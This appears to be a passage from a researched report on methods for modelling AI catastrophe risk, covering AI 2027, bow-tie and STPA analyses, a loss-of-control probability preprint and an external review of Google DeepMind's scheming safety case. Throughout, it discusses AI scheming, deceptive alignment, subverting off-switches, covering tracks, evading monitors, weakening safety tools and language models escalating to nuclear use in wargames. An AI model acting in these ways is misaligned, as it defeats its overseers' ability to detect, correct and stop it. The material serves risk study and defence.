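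The authors' replies to Johnson and others appear in the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*. The authors conceded that they had implemented the curve crudely, but said that accelerating growth was a real possibility and that they had relied more on a second method. Lifland later told AXRP that they had changed the model in response to some of titotal's points. He rejected titotal's doubts about the value of such forecasts.

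AI 2027 estimates that people would take about a hundred years to reach superintelligence without help from AI, and that AI would reduce this to about one. Steve Newman objected that nearly every part of AI research would have to speed up enormously, and that one slow part would hold back the rest. If 90% of the work went 250 times faster and the other 10% stayed at human speed, the whole would go less than 10 times faster.

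The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best people at every part of the research, no part has to stay at human speed. He agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit, and thought the important question was how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from each experiment.

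Newman's objection matters more to the threat model than titotal's. If the curve is wrong, the same events could happen later. But the plot depends on AI improving so quickly that a committee has to decide within weeks, on weak evidence, with a rival two months behind. If the change took ten years, outsiders would have more time to notice the secrecy and governments would have more time to negotiate.

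### Vivid details and missing surprises

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, but readers often have the opposite impression.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked people which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one group of 142 students, 85% chose the second. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The second option can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

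Some critics think people read the first option as "a bank teller who is not a feminist". Another of the experiments avoids that problem. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. Across the 115 forecasters, the geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. The more detailed story was rated over three times as likely, even though it was a special case of the other one. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of themselves.

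*AI 2027* is written as a story partly because, as Lifland put it, a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The conjunction experiments suggest that the same quality can make readers overestimate how likely the events are. The multiple-stage fallacy has the opposite effect, making a catastrophe look too unlikely. Separating the exact story from the broader outcome helps correct both errors. Lifland thought the specific goals that the story gives its AIs were perhaps 10–20% likely, but an AI with other goals could also take control, so the probability of losing control could be much higher than the probability of the story.

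Stories written one likely step at a time also leave out surprises. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story written this way will omit all three, since each is more likely not to happen. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The AI Futures Project used this example to explain why its median dates were later than the date in its story.

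Lifland made a similar point about stranger events. If such an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likelier option will never include it, even though the chance over two years is about 52%. He thought the scenario had probably ended up too normal, but that adding improbable events would have made it easy for critics to attack.

The rest mostly extends trends the authors already knew about, such as growing computing power, better coding by AI and rivalry with China. A forward story can show how familiar trends might combine, as theft and secrecy do in *AI 2027*. It is less likely to include a danger that no current trend suggests. More stories by people with different assumptions would help. The team offered prizes for them, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

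### Crisis games

In a game, the author gives up some control over what happens next. Players take the roles of governments, companies or AIs and respond to each other's moves. Someone playing the Chinese government may make a move that an American writer would not have considered.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, is one of the most extensive public records of AI scenario games. It draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams play governments and technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. They decide what to research and which policies to follow, and facilitators work out the consequences.

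The facilitators reported that races between teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These findings resemble the precursor states in *AI 2027*, but the two sources are not fully independent, because the game's designers also built competition over AI into its rules. The findings are therefore better evidence about how people behave in a race than about whether one will happen. They also come from the facilitators' experience, without a controlled comparison, and players face no real consequences for breaking an agreement.

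Researchers can control the conditions more tightly if AI models play every role. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models act as the leaders of eight fictional countries. On each turn, every country chose from a fixed list of actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games started peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

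All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so current ones may choose differently. But because the starting conditions and the list of actions are fixed, researchers can run the same games with a newer model and compare the results, which they can't do with a story or with new human players.

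## Methods that combine both directions

Kaplan suggested that an analyst start from a "middle state" and draw one tree backward and another forward. Engineers routinely use a similar diagram, called a bow-tie, which is one of several methods that use both directions in a single analysis.

### The bow-tie

The analyst writes one unwanted event in the centre of a diagram, then draws a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right, so that the diagram looks like a bow tie. The analyst then adds barriers on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the damage.

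For the warehouse, the central event could be "a fire starts". Suppose that the wiring develops a fault with probability 0.125 in a given year, and that an inspector misses half of such faults. A battery charger overheats with probability 0.2, and its cut-off switch fails one time in five. Either can start a fire:

P(fire) = 1 − (1 − 0.125 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 1 − 0.9375 × 0.96 = 0.1

The warehouse's earlier event tree, which took this 0.1 as given, forms the right side of the bow-tie. If water damage and burning cost the same as before, the owner loses an average of $8,105 a year.

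A second, independent detector would cut the chance of burning by about two thirds and the average loss to about $6,010. A better inspector, who missed only a quarter of the wiring faults, would cut the chance of burning by 30% but lower the average loss further, to about $5,670, because preventing a fire also prevents water damage to the stock. An owner who used only a fault tree for "the warehouse burned down" would have bought the detector, because it reduces the chance of burning more.

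Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AI company could put "the model copies itself" in the centre or, for a model already in use, "users bypass the safeguards on access". They like that the method covers controls, which gives a fuller picture of the risk, and that it takes less time than most alternatives. They warn that its simplicity makes it easy to oversimplify, and that it often records what people already know without producing new knowledge.

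Bow-tie diagrams can structure interviews about known risks. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) asked developers of AI agents to put a risk they had already tried to reduce at the centre of the diagram. The developers then filled in its causes and consequences, the controls they had applied, and what they had given up to apply them.

Barriers can be hard to classify as preventive or reactive. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example in which the central event is an AI providing information about dangerous bioweapons. It places filtering the training data on the left, as a preventive barrier, and censoring the model's output on the right, as a reactive one. But an output filter that blocks the answer stops the AI from providing the information, so it is preventive too. It would belong on the right if the central event were the model generating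 the information.

The knot also hides connections between the two sides. Suppose the wiring fault that starts a fire always cuts the power to the detector. Every wiring fire then destroys the warehouse, and the yearly chance of losing it rises from 0.0069 to about 0.065. An analyst who carries only the total probability of a fire across the knot, and uses the same detector reliability whatever the cause, still gets 0.0069.

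### A calculated chance of losing control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint posted in June, puts loss of control at the centre of a bow-tie diagram and calculates its probability by 2070. The median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The left side has six threats, including recursive self-improvement (an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable) and loss of corrigibility (it no longer accepts correction). Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, such as containment, shutdown mechanisms or international agreements. A threat leads to loss of control only if all its barriers fail, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the six results. The central values they chose work out as follows.

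| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Loss of corrigibility | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4%. The simulated median is slightly higher because some ranges extend further upward than downward. Misuse is the least likely threat to arise, but it contributes the second most because it faces only two barriers.

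The right side has six consequences: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent lock-in of non-human values, human marginalisation, and cascading global supply failures. Each has a severity score between 7 and 10 and its own barriers. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios.

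That conclusion appears to rest on a mistake. In the preprint's formula, the score for each consequence already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the 1.85 is low mainly because control is usually not lost. Without that factor, the central values give a total of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds consequences that can occur together. The score is weak evidence of how well people would cope after losing control.

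### How far the inputs can carry the result

The researchers took their probabilities from books, surveys and reports, although the preprint describes the figures as coming from experts. Often no source stated the number they needed, so they inferred one. For instance, they drew on informal role-playing experiments for the 60% chance that containment fails. In these experiments, one person, playing an AI, tried to persuade another to let it out.

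Several other inputs draw on Carlsmith's report and on surveys of AI researchers. The preprint's result therefore agrees with expert estimates partly because it uses such estimates as inputs. The original experts also had no data on how often a barrier stops an AI from escaping human control, and Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

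The narrow interval is more misleading than the median. Each of the 1,000 runs drew every input independently, so a high value for one tended to cancel a low value for another. But if experts are too optimistic about AI, they are probably too optimistic about many of the inputs at once. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the high end gives about 30%. Even changing only the six starting probabilities together moved the researchers' own result between 8.2% and 17.9%, well outside the reported interval.

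Shared causes could also raise the central estimate. The three barriers against deceptive alignment fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, which multiply to 0.135. If a model good enough to defeat one of them could usually defeat the others, the chance that all three fail could be as high as 0.45, which would raise this path's contribution from 2.7% to 9%.

The warehouse's wiring problem also appears in this bow-tie. One way to lose control is for an AI to subvert its off-switch, and one of the barriers on the right is a global emergency shutdown. In the model, the shutdown has the same chance of working however control was lost, but it would presumably work less often against an AI that had already subverted its off-switch.

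The researchers acknowledge that the preprint's barriers may not be independent and that its inputs are subjective. Its most useful result may be the ranking of assumptions by their effect on the estimate. The starting probabilities mattered most, followed by techniques for aligning AI, which moved the result between 11.5% and 14.1%. But this ranking depends partly on how wide a range the researchers gave each input, so it is more useful for deciding which assumptions to debate than for choosing safeguards.

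### Tracing from the system and from the harm

Another approach gives up precise numbers to search more widely. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment set out a framework that applies methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to general-purpose AI. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

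Assessors start with a structured list of "aspects" in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about subjects such as biology or human psychology.
- **Affordances:** what its connections and surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet.
- **Impact domains:** the parts of people's lives, society and nature where harm would occur.

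They take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider competence, where the AI succeeds at something people don't want, and incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. A system can combine the two, for example by carrying out a plan skilfully without understanding its side effects.

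Forward tracing runs from the first three categories towards the fourth. In one of the framework's examples, advanced reasoning leads to the exploitation of a computer security weakness, which disrupts infrastructure and then harms society. In backward tracing, the assessor starts with a harm and works out what it would require. Manipulating a whole society, for example, would require advanced psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

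This example suggests that the backward pass helps an assessor identify which aspects to examine together, because it starts from a specific harm. Reasoning and psychological knowledge might each seem harmless when examined separately, but the harm requires both. The framework has a separate procedure for examining pairs of aspects, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues also use the backward pass to check whether the forward analysis is complete. If it leads to an aspect that no forward path connected to that harm, the assessor has found a gap.

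Starting from an impact domain can also reveal precursor states outside the AI system. If people become worse at telling reliable information from false, an existing system could do new kinds of damage without improving. An assessor who only asked what a more capable model could do would have little reason to notice this change in people.

### Bands and recorded assumptions

To estimate the likelihood of a scenario, assessors split it into steps, such as:

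P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

They then place the whole scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A standard table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands avoid the false precision of the preprint's interval, though an assessor can still choose the wrong band.

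For every scenario, assessors record the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption were wrong. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, an assessor can enter this as partial evidence for one step of a misuse scenario and note how closely the test resembled real use. A reviewer who disagrees with the final risk level can then find the step where their judgment differs from the assessor's.

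Team members first make their estimates separately, then compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely. They keep the highest estimate that remains after discussion, to avoid underestimating the danger. The summary also shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that mild scenarios don't dilute a severe one. But a maximum can't show how risks accumulate. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, while the highest single estimate is still 1%. Readers therefore also need the separate table that counts the scenarios in each band.

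No published evidence yet shows that the backward pass finds risks that a forward pass would miss. Experts from established risk fields reviewed the framework and praised its two-way tracing, which they thought could help people overcome the biases that stop them from imagining new kinds of failure. However, they reviewed only the design and did not compare the lists of risks that different teams produced with it. According to the project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, an early version of the workbook came out in November 2024. It was still in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, and they had not yet published their planned case studies. Jackson and colleagues later called the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote that report.

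Some teams may skip the backward pass, because the workbook presents it as an option for complicated scenarios and a thorough assessment already takes a lot of time and expertise. Wisakanto and colleagues also concede that assessors may stick too closely to the examples in the list, and that two teams may not reach exactly the same risk levels.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Researchers in systems safety have a more basic objection to fault trees and bow-ties. These diagrams encourage analysts to look for the part that failed, but some accidents happen without any part failing.

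Suppose the warehouse's sprinklers no longer open automatically. When the alarm sounds, a guard opens the valve, but only after the manager confirms, because the company is tired of false alarms soaking its stock. One night the detector senses a fire, the guard calls at once, the manager confirms within the ten minutes the rules allow, and the guard opens the valve. Every part worked and everyone followed the rules, but the warehouse burns down because the fire needed only five minutes to get out of hand.

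An analyst could put "confirmation takes too long" in a fault tree, and the trees in the 1975 reactor study included human errors. The objection is that an analyst who asks what broke has no particular reason to think of slow confirmation.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* argues that AI makes this problem worse. The older methods work best on systems that behave predictably and don't learn. An AI system may acquire new abilities, and it can control other things while people try to control it. It may also cause harm while doing exactly what it learned to do in training.

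The paper uses a theory of accidents called STAMP, in which safety depends on keeping a system within certain limits, and an accident means that the controls did not keep it there. The method of analysis that goes with it is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps, which the warehouse can illustrate:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The losses are a burned warehouse and soaked stock. A hazard is a state that can lead to a loss under bad conditions, such as a fire with no water on it. Each hazard, turned around, becomes a requirement: if there is a fire, water must reach it in time.
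2. **Map who controls what.** The manager controls the guard, and the guard controls the valve. The detector sends information to the guard, who passes it on to the manager.
3. **Ask how each control action could be unsafe.** The guard might not open the valve during a fire, might open it when there is no fire, might open it too late, or might shut it too soon.
4. **Find the causes.** The guard or manager may decide badly despite having good information, or the information may be wrong or late. The order may not get through, or the valve may open and the fire keep burning.

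In the first step, the analyst reasons backward from the losses. There can be several losses, so the analysis includes the wet stock from the start. The analyst then examines every control action in the system, including those that nobody suspects. In this case, considering "too late" in the third step leads the analyst directly to the confirmation rule.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. However, the STAMP paper mostly considers a simple arrangement with one controller. It does not fully address groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or situations where nobody is in charge, all of which feature in the more alarming accounts of loss of control. The paper describes it as an open question whether the approach would work for AGI.

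### An imaginary AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses an AI coding agent in its own work. They based the company on public documents, including developers' safety frameworks and risk reports, and assumed it had a reasonable set of safeguards, such as monitoring and human review. They counted control as lost if people could no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the changes AI made inside the company in time to prevent serious harm.

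Before choosing their method, Carlucci and colleagues ruled out a numerical model because they had no past catastrophes or standard list of stages to draw on, and because they considered tests of how models are inclined to behave too immature. Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties need no numbers, but they rejected these too because they trace harm to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. If people lose control of AI gradually, there may be no such event to put at the centre of a bow-tie.

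STECA, or System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, examines the plan for a system before anyone studies how the system works in practice. Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety frameworks and current laws into one description of how the company governs its AI, then checked it for gaps. They found about 50 points to raise. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but often don't specify who keeps the underlying policies up to date. They mention the power to pause or restrict a model without naming anyone who holds it. One named officer can allow a model to be used inside the company before a full audit, but nobody has the authority to scale that use back.

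The finding covers only what outsiders can verify, so a real company may well have assigned these jobs without saying so. The finding matters most where the law already imposes a requirement, such as an assessment of catastrophic risk.

With STPA, the team identified six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. One unsafe control action is that the safety team stops the AI too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the warning was waiting in a queue, or because the safety team recognised the danger but needed approval to act.

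FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, goes in the forward direction. The analyst starts with ordinary work and asks what could happen when several activities vary within their normal limits at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues described the company's work as six connected activities and found four ways in which good safeguards could weaken:

- **Drift:** under pressure to be productive, people grant exceptions, relax alerts and review more work in the same time, so several safeguards weaken together.
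- **A sudden mismatch:** the company adopts a new model, but its monitoring still suits the old one.
- **Saturation:** the AI writes more and more of the code and tests that people use to judge its later work, so any bias it has becomes part of the standard.
- **Anchoring:** reviewers read the AI's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

Drift matters because the miss rates of independent safeguards multiply. If four such safeguards each miss 10% of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each miss rate rises to 20%, which might not alarm anyone responsible for a single safeguard, 16 in 10,000 get through.

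STECA showed that nobody is publicly responsible for keeping certain policies current, and the drift pattern describes what could follow. STPA showed that an intervention can come too late, and FRAM suggested that this could happen when monitoring results arrive after reviewers have already accepted the work. Most of these precursor states are in the organisation, not the AI model, so testing the model alone would not detect them.

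FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an AI that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid oversight. It also normally relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work is supposed to be done. They discarded two other patterns, one because the safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

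The team acknowledges that much depends on the analyst, who has to decide which losses count, where the system ends and who is a controller. They accept that other people working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, and they describe their results as "one defensible application of each method". They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection, not to remove them. The team also used language models to suggest and group many of the candidate scenarios, which may have affected what they considered.

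Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards or estimate their likelihood, because without a company's internal records the numbers would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They also could not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in practice. A company that used their list would have to check each item against its own records, such as how long its staff take to act on an alert and how many exceptions to its rules have accumulated.

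## What each method finds and misses: the evidence

Nobody can check a list of routes to an AI catastrophe against past cases, because there are none. But researchers have tried several of these methods on ordinary systems such as cars, train doors and aircraft, where they can at least compare one list with another. In one public case, outsiders also reworked an AI company's threat model and found routes to harm that the company had left out.

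### A car that won't start

Anyone who reviews a fault tree has to notice missing causes as well as judge the ones listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice missing causes. They gave people fault trees for a car that would not start, some with branches removed, and asked how likely the various causes were.

A person who notices that a branch is missing from the tree should give more weight to causes outside it. Suppose that of every 100 cars that won't start, 25 have a flat battery and 5 have a problem that isn't in the full tree. Deleting the battery branch raises the number of cars whose problem isn't in the tree from 5 to 30, so estimates for "everything else" should rise too. In the experiment, people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

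Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. This is roughly the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the split is under an OR gate instead of an AND gate. For example, the 2026 preprint that calculated a chance of losing control listed five threats covering the AI's own behaviour and only one covering malicious misuse. Readers might take misuse more seriously if the diagram had separate boxes for criminals, terrorists and states.

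The missing branches are the bigger problem for AI threat models. If people hardly react when someone removes a major cause, they will probably also underestimate the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Expert review may not correct this, because reviewers would have to notice a branch that isn't on the page, whereas the expert who caught SaferAI's falsified probabilities could see them.

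The experiment tested people reading a tree someone else had drawn, so it doesn't measure how many causes people miss when they draw their own.

### Attack trees and misuse cases

Other experiments compare what people find with different methods. One pair, attack trees and misuse cases, comes from computer security. A misuse case begins with the normal ways people use a system and adds someone who wants to abuse it.

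Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases in experiments with students, who tended to find more threats with attack trees. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their own workplaces and confirmed the result. It also found that misuse cases tended to reveal threats from earlier stages of a system's development than attack trees did.

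The backward method therefore produced more threats, but the other method was better at drawing attention to some of them. If the same holds for AI, a company that used only attack trees might overlook dangers that come from early decisions, such as what to train a model on. We can't tell from either finding which threats were most serious.

### Three methods on the same three systems

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and STPA. Fault trees work backward. FMEA works forward, with the analyst asking how each component could fail and what the consequences would be. STPA starts from losses and then examines every control action.

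The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision, using a different method for each. The groups rotated so that all three methods were used on each system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and two hours of work, then agreed as a group on a list of safety requirements for the software. The averages were as follows.

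| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA took the longest, but the groups using it still listed about 45% more requirements per minute than the groups using fault trees. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use.

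The first column compares only how many requirements each method produced. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe it as the share of all reported requirements that each method found, but the three shares add up to 100%. That would happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. So we can't tell from the column whether the STPA groups found all the requirements the fault-tree groups found and more, or quite different ones.

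The experiment also had no independent list of what each system needed, so a long list could contain trivial items. A fault tree explains one accident at a time, which is a disadvantage when the task is to list requirements. The classification behind the second column comes partly from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. The comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. The differences in the first column are statistically significant, but we can't infer from an experiment this small how professionals would do.

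Reports from the nuclear industry reach similar conclusions. Teikari (2014), who reviewed the methods for use on nuclear control systems in Finland, noted that in some systems STPA had found faults that the older methods missed. A document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission states that STPA can be more effective than fault trees or FMEA for hazards with systemic causes, and cites research independent of its developers. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a thesis in favour of STPA, Thomas argues that fault trees miss causes such as flawed requirements. The rule that gave the warehouse manager ten minutes to confirm an alarm is one such requirement.

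### What carries over to AI

The car experiment probably applies best to AI, because it tests how people read a diagram. People who miss large gaps in a tree for a familiar machine are unlikely to do better with a tree for a technology that nobody fully understands.

The comparisons of methods carry over less well to AI. The Stuttgart students had design documents for systems with a clear purpose and boundary. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* found that graduate students with no experience of security modelling did about as well as security experts. They covered most of the threats and consequences the experts identified, and found some the experts had not, but the system was familiar and the scope was well defined. An AI company that wanted the same help from outsiders would first have to tell them what its system consists of and who uses it and for what.

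The comparisons suggest that the method people use affects which dangers they list, and that a second group may find dangers the first group missed. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is an example from AI.

### Google DeepMind's argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, the argument was:

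1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The first step reasons backward from severe harm to what a model would need to cause it. In a fault tree, misaligned goals, high stealth and situational awareness would be three inputs to an AND gate and would form the only minimal cut set, so ruling out any one of them would rule out the harm. This is convenient for a developer, who can test for stealth and situational awareness instead of proving that the model's goals are good, which is harder.

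The company set its threshold for stealth by comparing AI with its own employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

### Routes that needed neither ability

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers, with experience in system safety, machine learning and AI governance, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They looked for gaps in the logic, examined the cited evidence, and wrote counter-arguments. They also worked out for themselves how a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, developing four routes after a group brainstorm.

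| Route to severe harm | Is stealth needed? | Is situational awareness needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens the company's safety tools, and a later model exploits the gaps | Generally not | Probably |
| People rely on AI so much that they no longer understand or control their own systems | No | No |
| A misaligned model causes the harm directly | Less than the company assumed | Less than the company assumed |
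| An employee's mistake gives a model too much access or freedom | Helpful, not necessary | Helpful, not necessary |

In one example of the last route, an engineer lets a coding assistant work on systems close to live services. The assistant changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Under normal load, the new settings start a chain of failures that takes down cloud services for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The outage doesn't depend on the model deceiving anyone or detecting where it is running.

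The second route doesn't require a misaligned model. A team hands over small tasks, sees good results, and gradually checks less, until nobody understands the software well enough to notice when something is wrong. The three-method study of an imaginary AI company found a similar drift.

For the third route, the reviewers pointed out that a model's instructions, tools and stored notes can supply some of what the company had looked for in the model itself. They may contain information about the model's situation, so it has less to work out. A series of steps can also add up to harm even when each one looks harmless to the people or programs watching.

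### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Two real events supported the reviewers' case. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, this cost the British economy alone up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

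In both cases, people under ordinary oversight did enormous damage without hiding anything. It was enough that they had access to a powerful channel and the usual checks failed. This contradicts the company's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Both events were accidents, so they show that a mistake in the right place can do severe damage without stealth. They are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage by a model, which people may be better or worse at catching than honest mistakes.

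### A missing OR branch

If the reviewers are right, the company's tree lacks an OR gate near the top:

The company's tree: harm = misaligned AND stealthy AND aware

The reviewers' tree: harm = (misaligned AND stealthy AND aware) OR some other route

Proving that the model lacks stealth brings the chance of harm to zero in the first tree but removes only one branch in the second. The warehouse is like the second tree because either a wiring fault or an overheated battery charger can start a fire, with yearly probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.04. Perfect wiring would reduce the yearly chance of a fire from 0.1 to 0.04, but someone whose fault tree omitted the charger would report that it had fallen to zero.

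Better tests of stealth can't fix this, because some branches don't depend on stealth. The reviewers did not estimate how likely those branches are, and only judged the three examples of employee error "moderately plausible" without further safeguards. If a missing branch almost never leads to harm, leaving it out makes the company's argument incomplete but does not make its conclusion far wrong.

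### What the company meant to claim

Whether the branch is missing depends on what the company set out to show. The safety case's headline claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the body mostly discusses a much narrower risk, which is severe harm through scheming by a model used inside the company.

The narrow reading excludes employee error and over-reliance on a well-behaved model. It also makes part of the argument's first step true by definition, since scheming is covert and so requires some stealth. The reviewers agree that one of the company's sources supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness. The narrow reading still includes the routes in which a misaligned model acts against its developer, and the disagreement there is about how much ability the model would need. The company said it would need the stealth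 of the most skilled humans. The reviewers thought it might need less, because AI might produce so much code that people could not check it all carefully.

The company had itself listed several objections of this sort. It acknowledged that a model might act faster than people can follow, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, or work under weaker oversight because strong oversight costs money. The reviewers complained that the company went ahead with its argument without resolving these objections.

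Google DeepMind clarified the headline claim before the review began. As the reviewers understood it, the wording was deliberately broad because the company assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The company had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from it.

The safety case's purpose was also unclear. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it played some part in the decision to release the model. Yet the September 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and its misalignment thresholds as illustrative. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a real deployment decision, which may be too strict for a piece of research. They said that its gaps reflect the state of the field, not just one company, and praised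 it for setting out its argument more openly than most.

The next edition, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared ten days before the date on the review. It adds a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company "cannot rule out" that they could significantly undermine human control. It defines stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a lower threshold than matching the best humans. This moves partway towards the reviewers' position on how much stealth is dangerous. But the level still requires both abilities, so a model could fall below it and still be dangerous in a way that needs neither.

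### The evidence for the second step

The second step, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the abilities, relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven were versions of one puzzle, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it is bad at using tools, or because it is aware of its situation but doesn't act on it.

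Only two of the stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitoring system, gave much support to the company's case. In another test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught, which counted against the company's case, although the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth. The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests examined the model largely by itself, whereas in real use it would have tools, memory and access to company systems.

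### How far to trust the reviewers' list

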